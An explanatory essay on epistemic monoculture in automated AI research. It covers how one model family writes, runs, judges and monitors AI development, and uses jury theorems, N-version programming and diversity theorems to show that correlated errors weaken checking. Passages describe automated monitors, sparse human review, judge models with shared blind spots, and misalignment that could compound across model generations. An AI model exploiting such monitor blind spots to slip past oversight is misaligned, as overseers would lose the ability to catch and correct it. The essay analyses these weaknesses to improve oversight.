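# Epistemic monoculture in automated AI research: what is lost when one model family does everything

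## What it means for one model family to do AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to build and test other AI models. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and store what they have learned in billions of numbers called weights. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which take a goal, write and run code to achieve it, read the results and continue, sometimes for hours, without human intervention. Building a language model largely involves writing code and running experiments, so developers could use their agents to work on the next model.

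Developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In 2026, models began doing more of the work, and at more stages.

A developer also tends to use its own models. Anthropic runs its research on Claude. Google's engineers work with Gemini, although some staff at Google DeepMind may also use an Anthropic coding tool, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. So one model family often does much of both the research and the checking. This risks producing an epistemic monoculture, a research community whose members are so similar in method or outlook that they explore the same options and miss the same errors.

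### One turn of the research cycle

People still choose most of the questions. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says its staff have an advantage in research taste, the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test how far Claude has caught up, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. But the company had deliberately picked moments where the researcher had room to improve. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move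 was already strong, the models won only about 20%. The test is evidence that models are getting better at the small choices inside an investigation, but it is weak evidence about who should choose what to investigate.

Google DeepMind has already handed some of those choices to AI agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it for the next Gemini. The laboratory has not disclosed the size of that share.

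A model, called the teacher, can also write training data for another model, called the student. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, lists generated training data among the things that make self-improvement partly practical today. But the headline figures from Anthropic and Google cover code and research tasks, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a new model's training data its predecessor wrote, or how closely people inspect that data.

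The largest numbers are for training. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI now generates 75% of new code, which human developers review. Neither figure means that the models work unaided, because a model can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what it is for and corrects it along the way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

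Models also run the experiments. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

A more open-ended trial, also from April 2026, concerned whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Nine Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. They shared their findings through a common forum, as The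 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

At Anthropic, Claude often grades the work too, acting as a judge model (a model that scores or compares models' outputs). An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer does improve error detection. People review code as well, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude also scores whole working sessions. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most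 open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and a Claude judge decided whether each session succeeded.

The same goes for the best-known figure on automation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, up from below 1% in February. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, and does none of it fully autonomously. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level of automation.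 Moderate grading errors would hardly reverse such a steep trend, but the exact percentage is less trustworthy.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, too many for people to monitor. One automated system checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions that month. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. An automated ranking then selects the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, for a person to read, IT之家 reports.

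At the end of the cycle, the company must make an overall safety assessment of the next model. It weighs many pieces of evidence to judge how likely the model is to be safe in some stated respect. People still make this judgement, and outsiders sometimes check it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of one such assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Google also commissions external safety testing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its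 own risk teams.

It is less clear how much all this speeds up AI development. METR spent 11 weeks looking into Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

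Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In its October safety report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements may differ partly because companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some use it for any help a model gives in improving models, and others only for a model that builds its successor without people. Kavukcuoglu apparently meant help to human scientists.

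### Lineage and its degrees

A lineage, or model family, is a set of models linked by descent. These links vary widely in strength, and "the same family" can refer to any of them.

The closest link between two models is identical weights. Two running copies of one model differ only in their inputs and in the randomness with which they pick words. The same model can also be sold under different names. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards and customers. A laboratory that used one to check the other would therefore gain very little variety.

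Models can also share a base model. Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of general text, then train it further to be an assistant or to specialize in reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek made both its general assistant DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from one base model. Models like these share most of their training data and differ only in their later training.

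Successive models from one developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, are more loosely related. Outsiders often don't know whether two releases share a base model. Even releases with different base models come from the same company, which probably built them with much of the same data and many of the same methods. The older model now also writes some of the newer one's code.

Finally, one model may have learned from another's outputs, even if different companies made them. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its R1 model. The resulting models combine one company's original weights with what they learned from another company's data. A laboratory that buys a model from a competitor to check its work may therefore get less independence than it expects.

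The research cycle contains more than one of these links. When Anthropic writes that "a separate Claude" judged a comparison, the judge is a separate run but belongs to the same family as the models it judges. That judge had seen how the session ended, which the competing models had not, and better information can help a model catch mistakes made by others in its family. But it may still tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as they do.

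### Monocultures of knowing and of knowers

The idea of a scientific monoculture comes from work on human scientists and their tools. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, took the term from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but exposes the whole field to the same pest. They expected AI tools to have a similar effect on science, because cheap and productive methods spread. They sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles: an Oracle that digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate that stands in for real data, a Quant that analyses data too large for people, and an Arbiter that judges the finished work. In 2024 these were mostly proposals for different tools in different fields. The cycle above has a rough counterpart to each role, and at Anthropic one model family fills most of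 them.

Messeri and Crockett distinguish two kinds of monoculture. A monoculture of knowing concerns how people do research, and it arises when one way of asking and settling questions displaces the others. Their example is social science, where studies moved online and questionnaires, which are easy to put on a web page, gained ground on measurements of behaviour. They warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all the hypotheses there are. An AI laboratory might develop this kind of monoculture by favouring problems that come with a score, because agents do so well on them.

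A monoculture of knowers concerns who does the research. Every investigator has a standpoint, a background that affects which questions seem worth asking and how the evidence looks. AI tools also have standpoints, which come from their training data and developers. Scientists may treat these tools as neutral, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of objectivity. When one model family does all the research, it is nearly a literal monoculture of knowers. Thirty thousand agents from one family look like a large research community but may amount to far fewer points of view.

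Either monoculture can exist without the other. Models from five unrelated developers, all trying to raise the same benchmark score, would be several knowers with one way of knowing. Copies of one model instructed to use five different methods would be one knower with, at least nominally, several ways of knowing.

Messeri and Crockett's account is a limited guide to automated AI research. It is an argument rather than a measurement, and the evidence it cites for the value of diversity comes from human teams, whose members differ in training, gender and experience. It is not clear what would correspond to a standpoint when the task is to speed up training code. But Messeri and Crockett also argue that better models would not remove the problem, because it lies in how a community distributes work and trust. This argument applies fairly directly to AI laboratories.

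### Narrower search and weaker error detection

Messeri and Crockett write that monocultures make science "less innovative and more vulnerable to errors". A community can suffer either of these harms without the other.

A narrower search means that researchers never try some ideas that would have worked, and nobody notices because nobody ran the experiments. Weaker error detection means that mistakes survive checking because the checker is prone to the same ones. The value of a second opinion depends on how independent its errors are. The farming metaphor fits shared errors well, since one blight can take a whole field, but it is less useful for describing ideas that nobody tried.

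Anthropic's speed test shows that a narrow search and unreliable checking are separate problems. If every Claude agent tries the same few tricks to make the code faster, a better trick may go undiscovered for years. But a trick that breaks the program still fails the correctness checks, which do not depend on any Claude model's judgment. The opposite problem arises if agents from many families propose very different experiments and one judge model scores them all. Any flaw that the judge cannot recognise then gets through, whichever family proposed the experiment.

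A narrow search mainly leads to missed discoveries, possibly including some about safety, while an undetected error can end up in the next model, which then helps build and grade the one after it. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way as they build their successors. The argument that a single lineage weakens oversight starts from this possibility.

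The remedies also differ. To widen a search, a laboratory needs different researchers, or the same researchers with different instructions. To catch more errors, it may be enough to change only the checker. METR's review of the risk report, for example, did not change how Anthropic does its research, but it raised the possibility that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

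## Independent errors and why checking depends on them

A new checker catches more errors only if it tends to be wrong on different questions from the researcher. Ideally, their errors are independent, meaning that finding one wrong on a question does not make it more likely that the other is wrong on it too. If each is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%.

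Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two reasoners are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. If both have error rate e, they are both wrong on a fraction e² + ρe(1 − e) of questions. At the 10% error rate above, that is 2.8% of questions if ρ is 0.2 and 8.2% if ρ is 0.8. With ρ at 0.8, when one reasoner is wrong, the other is also wrong 82% of the time.

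### Disagreement, diversity and working apart

How often two reasoners disagree is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent, though it is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers. Two reasoners who are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on only about 2% of yes-or-no questions. Two who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 21%, about ten times as often, even though their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

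Diversity means differences in reasoners' backgrounds, information and ways of thinking. It tends to make their errors less correlated, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For example, a physicist and a lawyer may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

People who work separately can still make correlated errors. Voters in a secret ballot don't affect one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against concluding that their errors are independent. They may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Any such common cause makes them more likely to be wrong together. Two runs of one AI model on separate machines also have a common cause of error, because they use the same weights even though they never communicate.

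### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for consulting many people comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. He considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that its chance of being right approaches 100%.

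The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is slightly biased towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but the bias shows over many. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Without independence, the majority can lose all its advantage over a single member. If the 101 members always vote alike, their majority is right 60% of the time, just like any one of them. Real groups fall somewhere between full independence and identical voting.

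### The effective number of reasoners

Suppose n reasoners each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared size of an error, when errors centre on zero), and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average has two parts. Each of the n reasoners contributes σ²/n² alone, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ²/n². The total is

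σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent reasoners would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, the number of independent reasoners whose average would be as reliable:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ between reasoners' errors is 0.2, 100 reasoners count as about 4.8 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.8, they count as about 1.25. As the number of reasoners grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so even small correlations matter in a large group.

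| Number of reasoners | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| 30,000 | 99.7 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

The last row has as many reasoners as Anthropic had research agents in August 2026, but nobody has published an error correlation for those agents.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work and finds that nine AI judges count as about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten count as about 3.5.

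The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula compares the variances of raw average errors only if every judge's errors vary equally. Because the formula concerns averages, it doesn't directly give the chance that a majority vote is wrong. It also leaves out constant bias. If every member overestimates by 5% every time, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and ρ doesn't measure it.

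### A researcher and a checker

In most checking, one party produces a result and another looks for mistakes in it. Suppose a researcher makes errors in 10% of results, and a checker misses 20% of errors, whoever made them. Of 1,000 results, 100 are wrong. The checker catches 80 of those and misses the other 20, which are 2% of all results.

Now suppose the checker can't detect half of this researcher's errors, perhaps because both learned the same mistaken method, and misses 20% of the rest. It then misses all 50 errors in the first half and 10 of the other 50. That leaves 60 undetected errors, or 6% of results, three times as many as before.

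A checker's miss rate depends on whose errors it is checking. The second checker is worse for this researcher, since it misses 60% of errors instead of 20%. But it might miss only 20% of the errors that other researchers make, and anyone who tested it on their work would think it as good as the first. A laboratory that measures a miss rate on one kind of error therefore can't assume that it holds for another.

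The blind spot also limits how much more or better checking can help. A second checker that shares it, but is otherwise independent, reduces the 60 missed errors to 52. Adding more such checkers could not bring the number below 50, and neither could making the first checker perfect on the errors it can detect. But a second checker that misses 20% of errors of every kind, independently of the first, would leave only 12. So once a blind spot accounts for most of the remaining errors, one checker without it may catch more of them than any number of checkers that share it.

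### A jury whose members all see the same evidence

Even careful checkers with no shared blind spot can only be so accurate as a group if they all rely on the same information. Dietrich and List (2004) worked out this limit in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate clue about whether the defendant is guilty, but in a real courtroom the facts produce one body of evidence, and every juror votes on that.

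In an earlier draft under the same title, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine the wind blowing an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Even an ideal reader, who drew the best possible conclusion from the evidence, would convict. The model therefore treats whether a juror interprets the evidence as the ideal reader would separately from whether the evidence points to the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal reader, and once the evidence is fixed, the jurors interpret it independently.

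As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader, so its chance of reaching the true verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads in 5% of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One juror reaches the truth in 77% of cases, and a majority of 11 in about 94%. Adding more jurors brings this closer to 95% but never above it. When the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is less likely to reach the truth, because a single juror sometimes gets there by misreading the evidence and a large majority almost never does.

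This differs from a moderate error correlation in a classical jury. Dietrich and List note that in most earlier models of dependent votes, the jury's accuracy still approached 100% as the jury grew, only more slowly. In their model, it approaches a lower limit. Even that limit may be optimistic, because the model assumes that jurors interpret the evidence independently. If they also share a way of misreading it, their accuracy may never reach 95%.

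New evidence can reveal errors that reviewers miss because they all rely on the same report. Suppose an agent's report on an experiment leaves out that some test questions had leaked into the training data. A hundred reviewers who see only the report may all approve it. One reviewer who inspects the data or reruns the experiment could discover the leak, even if that reviewer is another copy of the same model.

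### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had a practical reason to test whether people who work apart make independent errors, because N-version programming relies on it. In this method, separate teams write versions of one program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two given versions fail together on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used another pair around Gothenburg.

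John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

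Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on the same input every time. We would expect fewer than one shared failure by chance. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers and classmates can't be the whole explanation.

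Some of the shared faults were mistakes in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. More than one student remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same faults as others.

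### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proposed that some inputs are harder than others, an explanation that doesn't require the programmers to have had any contact or common schooling. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random fail independently on x, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

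Nobody knows in advance which input will come up, however, so one has to average over inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The chance that both programs fail is therefore

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. When one program fails, this suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Difficulty is a common cause of both failures, much like the jurors' shared evidence.

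The effect can be large. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the rest. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example they do so on 0.37%, about a hundred times as often.

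Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The effective number of independent reasoners has the same limitation, since a panel worth five on average may be worth barely more than one on the hardest questions.

A laboratory can reduce the effect of difficulty on shared failures by using different methods, because what is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The covariance between these difficulties replaces the variance in the model, and it measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods. If A's hard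 inputs tend to be B's easy ones, the covariance is negative, and two programs, one from each method, fail together even less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues consider a positive covariance more realistic, though still smaller than the variance for a single method.

But a different method may also be less reliable. Suppose programs from method A fail on 1% of inputs, and two of them fail together on 0.2%. If programs from method B fail on 10% of inputs, independently of A's failures, an A program and a B program fail together on only 0.1%, so the mixed pair is safer than two A programs. If B's programs fail on 30%, the mixed pair fails together on 0.3%, and two A programs are safer. A laboratory faces the same trade-off when it considers a weaker checker from another model family.

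### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment angered some advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers, a small problem and too few acceptance tests. Their own later study of six flight-control programs found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance. They concluded that similar errors would be rare with a disciplined process.

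Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures. Two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also fixed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their own programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far below the rates UCLA had published for its earlier experiments. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

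Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger case on the narrow question. They claimed only that independence failed for this one problem and that reliability estimates that assume it may be far too optimistic, not that several versions are no better than one. By their own figures, groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on about one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that, despite these averages, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

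Mark Joseph, one of the critics and a former student of Avizienis, held that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only when a majority makes similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed, which is fair if it must intercept a missile. Joseph's point matters more for checking, because a checker can often stop and call a person. On the A310, a disagreement between the two programs disconnected the system, and backup procedures took over. In such a setting, wrong answers at least raise an alarm unless they match.

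More testing may not remove the shared errors. In a later comparison of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest in their reply that this is because test designers are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving AI coding agents the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains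 them. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with roughly seventeenfold for the students' programs. In both experiments a single bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and two correct programs easily outvote a bad one. But among the AI-written programs that failed at all, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and voting can't help when two of the three programs in a group share their failures.

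All these experiments could detect dependence because the programs failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. Aviation authorities want critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Anyone who multiplies the small failure probabilities of several safety checks on an AI model relies on the same assumption.

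## Whether a group of different reasoners does better than a group of the best

Voting and averaging combine answers that people have already reached, but in research one person often takes an idea as far as they can and a colleague carries on from there. Such a group may get further if its members get stuck in different places, even if some of them are worse at the job alone. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, built the best-known model of this effect and summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability".

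### A relay of searchers

In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and the aim is to find the most valuable one. The solutions might be designs for a petrol engine, valued by their efficiency. A searcher starts at one solution, compares it with a few others and moves whenever it finds a better one. Its heuristic, or rule of thumb, determines which others it looks at. The searcher gets stuck when none of these is better, and the solution it has reached may be much worse than the best one.

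In a group, the first member searches until it is stuck, and the next starts from that point. The members keep taking turns until none of them can improve the solution.

Hong and Page simulated searchers looking for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, where each point had a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three different step lengths between 1 and 12. One with steps of 1, 4 and 11 would look one point ahead, then four, then 11, move whenever it found a higher value, and stop when all three steps failed. Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible searchers by the average value at which they stopped, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best groups averaged 92.56 and the random groups 94.53. When steps could be as long as 20, the difference was larger, with the best groups averaging 93.52 and the random groups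 96.08.

The best searchers did worse together because they were so alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine, and the random group did better than the group of the best on 97.6% of 1,000 circles. On one circle, all nine top searchers had both 4 and 12 among the step lengths in their heuristics. A group this similar tries few different step lengths, so its members get stuck at many of the same points.

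The searchers in the random groups were also nearly as able as the best ones. In one typical run of Hong and Page's simulation, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about mixing strong reasoners with much weaker ones.

### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It relies on these assumptions, some of which critics later had to make explicit:

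- All searchers value the solutions in the same way, no two solutions have the same value, and there is one best solution.
- A searcher never moves to a worse solution, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- Every searcher fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one kind of searcher in the pool can make progress.
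- One kind of searcher has a higher average score than any other.
- The pool holds unlimited copies of each kind, and a random draw has some chance of picking any of them.

Under the theorem's assumptions, with probability one, there is a number N₁ and a larger number N such that N₁ searchers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ of N searchers drawn at random.

The proof first shows that a large random group almost certainly finds the best solution. Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest kind of searcher. At least one kind of searcher can improve on any solution short of the best, so a randomly drawn searcher is stuck at such a solution with probability at most 1 − m. All n members of a group are stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If there are s solutions, the chance that all the members are stuck at any one of the inferior ones is at most (s − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ, which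 approaches zero as the group grows.

If N is large enough, the group of the best consists of copies of one searcher, because the draw contains more than N₁ copies of the best kind and these fill the group. A second copy can't make progress where the first got stuck, so the group does only as well as one member, and by assumption that member sometimes fails. Hong and Page note that the members are identical only because this version of the theorem has finitely many solutions, and that in a more general version they are similar.

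The theorem is relevant to research by a single model because a laboratory that runs thousands of copies of the highest-ranked available model has assembled the theorem's group of the best reasoners.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) contains an example small enough to check by hand. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum. The table shows the solution where each of three searchers stops.

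| Searcher | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | d | d | 75% |
| 2 | a | c | c | d | 69% |
| 3 | b | b | c | d | 69% |

Searcher 1 is the best alone. But if two copies of it start at a, the first moves to b and gets stuck, and the second can't help. Their average stays at 75%. If searcher 2 replaces the second copy, searcher 1 moves from a to b, searcher 2 moves from b to c, and searcher 1 then moves from c to d. This pair reaches the best solution from every starting point. Even searchers 2 and 3, each worse than searcher 1, average 81% together.

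Searchers 1 and 3, however, average only 75% together, because searcher 3 gets stuck everywhere searcher 1 does, and also at c. Adding a different searcher helps only if it can make progress where the others cannot.

### Whether the result is trivial

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the theorem a misuse of mathematics and argued that it was false as stated. Hong and Page had not ruled out ties, so a searcher could count as making progress by moving between two equally good solutions. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, and Grim and colleagues point out that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book.

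Thompson's more serious charge was that the corrected theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. The assumptions guarantee that all the kinds of searcher together always find the best solution, and that the best searcher alone sometimes doesn't. It follows almost at once that the whole pool beats copies of the best searcher. To show what the random draws add, Thompson imagined six kinds of searcher, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every kind. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best searcher more than 50 times, so the top 50 are all copies of it. Employers couldn't use this as hiring advice, because choosing 50 employees from six applicants would require copies of the same person.

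Thompson is right that the theorem is simple and that it gives no guidance on hiring people. But the objection about clones doesn't apply to software. Thompson makes this distinction too, noting that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably wouldn't. A laboratory that runs many copies of one model risks the same duplication of work.

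Thompson also argued that the theorem does not explain the simulation. The second-highest point on the circle is usually too far from the highest for any searcher to reach it in one step, so every searcher gets stuck there, contrary to the theorem's assumptions. Perhaps the random groups won because they were random, since randomness improves many algorithms. To test this, Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

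The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that by some other measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues, who include Singer, point out that Hong and Page compared heuristics position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) counted as completely different, although both searchers try the same three step lengths. Grim and colleagues instead measured how many of the available step lengths a group's members cover between them. Groups they built to cover as many as possible did significantly better than random groups. This answers the claim about randomness well, but the theorem is still just as simple.

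### When the best do better

On a random circle, a high score is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues found that a searcher's success on one circle did not predict its success on another. They argue that a high-scoring searcher is therefore not an expert, because expertise should carry over to similar problems. Someone who can judge the fuel economy of this year's cars, for example, should also do well with next year's.

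To model expertise, they made the problems smoother by setting random values only every few points and drawing straight lines between them, so neighbouring solutions had similar values. Searchers that did well on one circle then tended to do well on others. With steps of up to 12, the nine best searchers overtook nine randomly chosen searchers once the random values were more than about four points apart on average. Their lead was small. At a spacing of six, the best groups scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

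Random groups regained the lead when the longest possible step was at least roughly three times the spacing, because a uniform group then had more step lengths to miss. Diversity was also a greater advantage in larger groups and when a tournament replaced the relay. In a tournament, everyone searches from the same point at once and then continues from the best solution anyone found. Groups that mixed top searchers with random ones often beat groups made up of only one kind.

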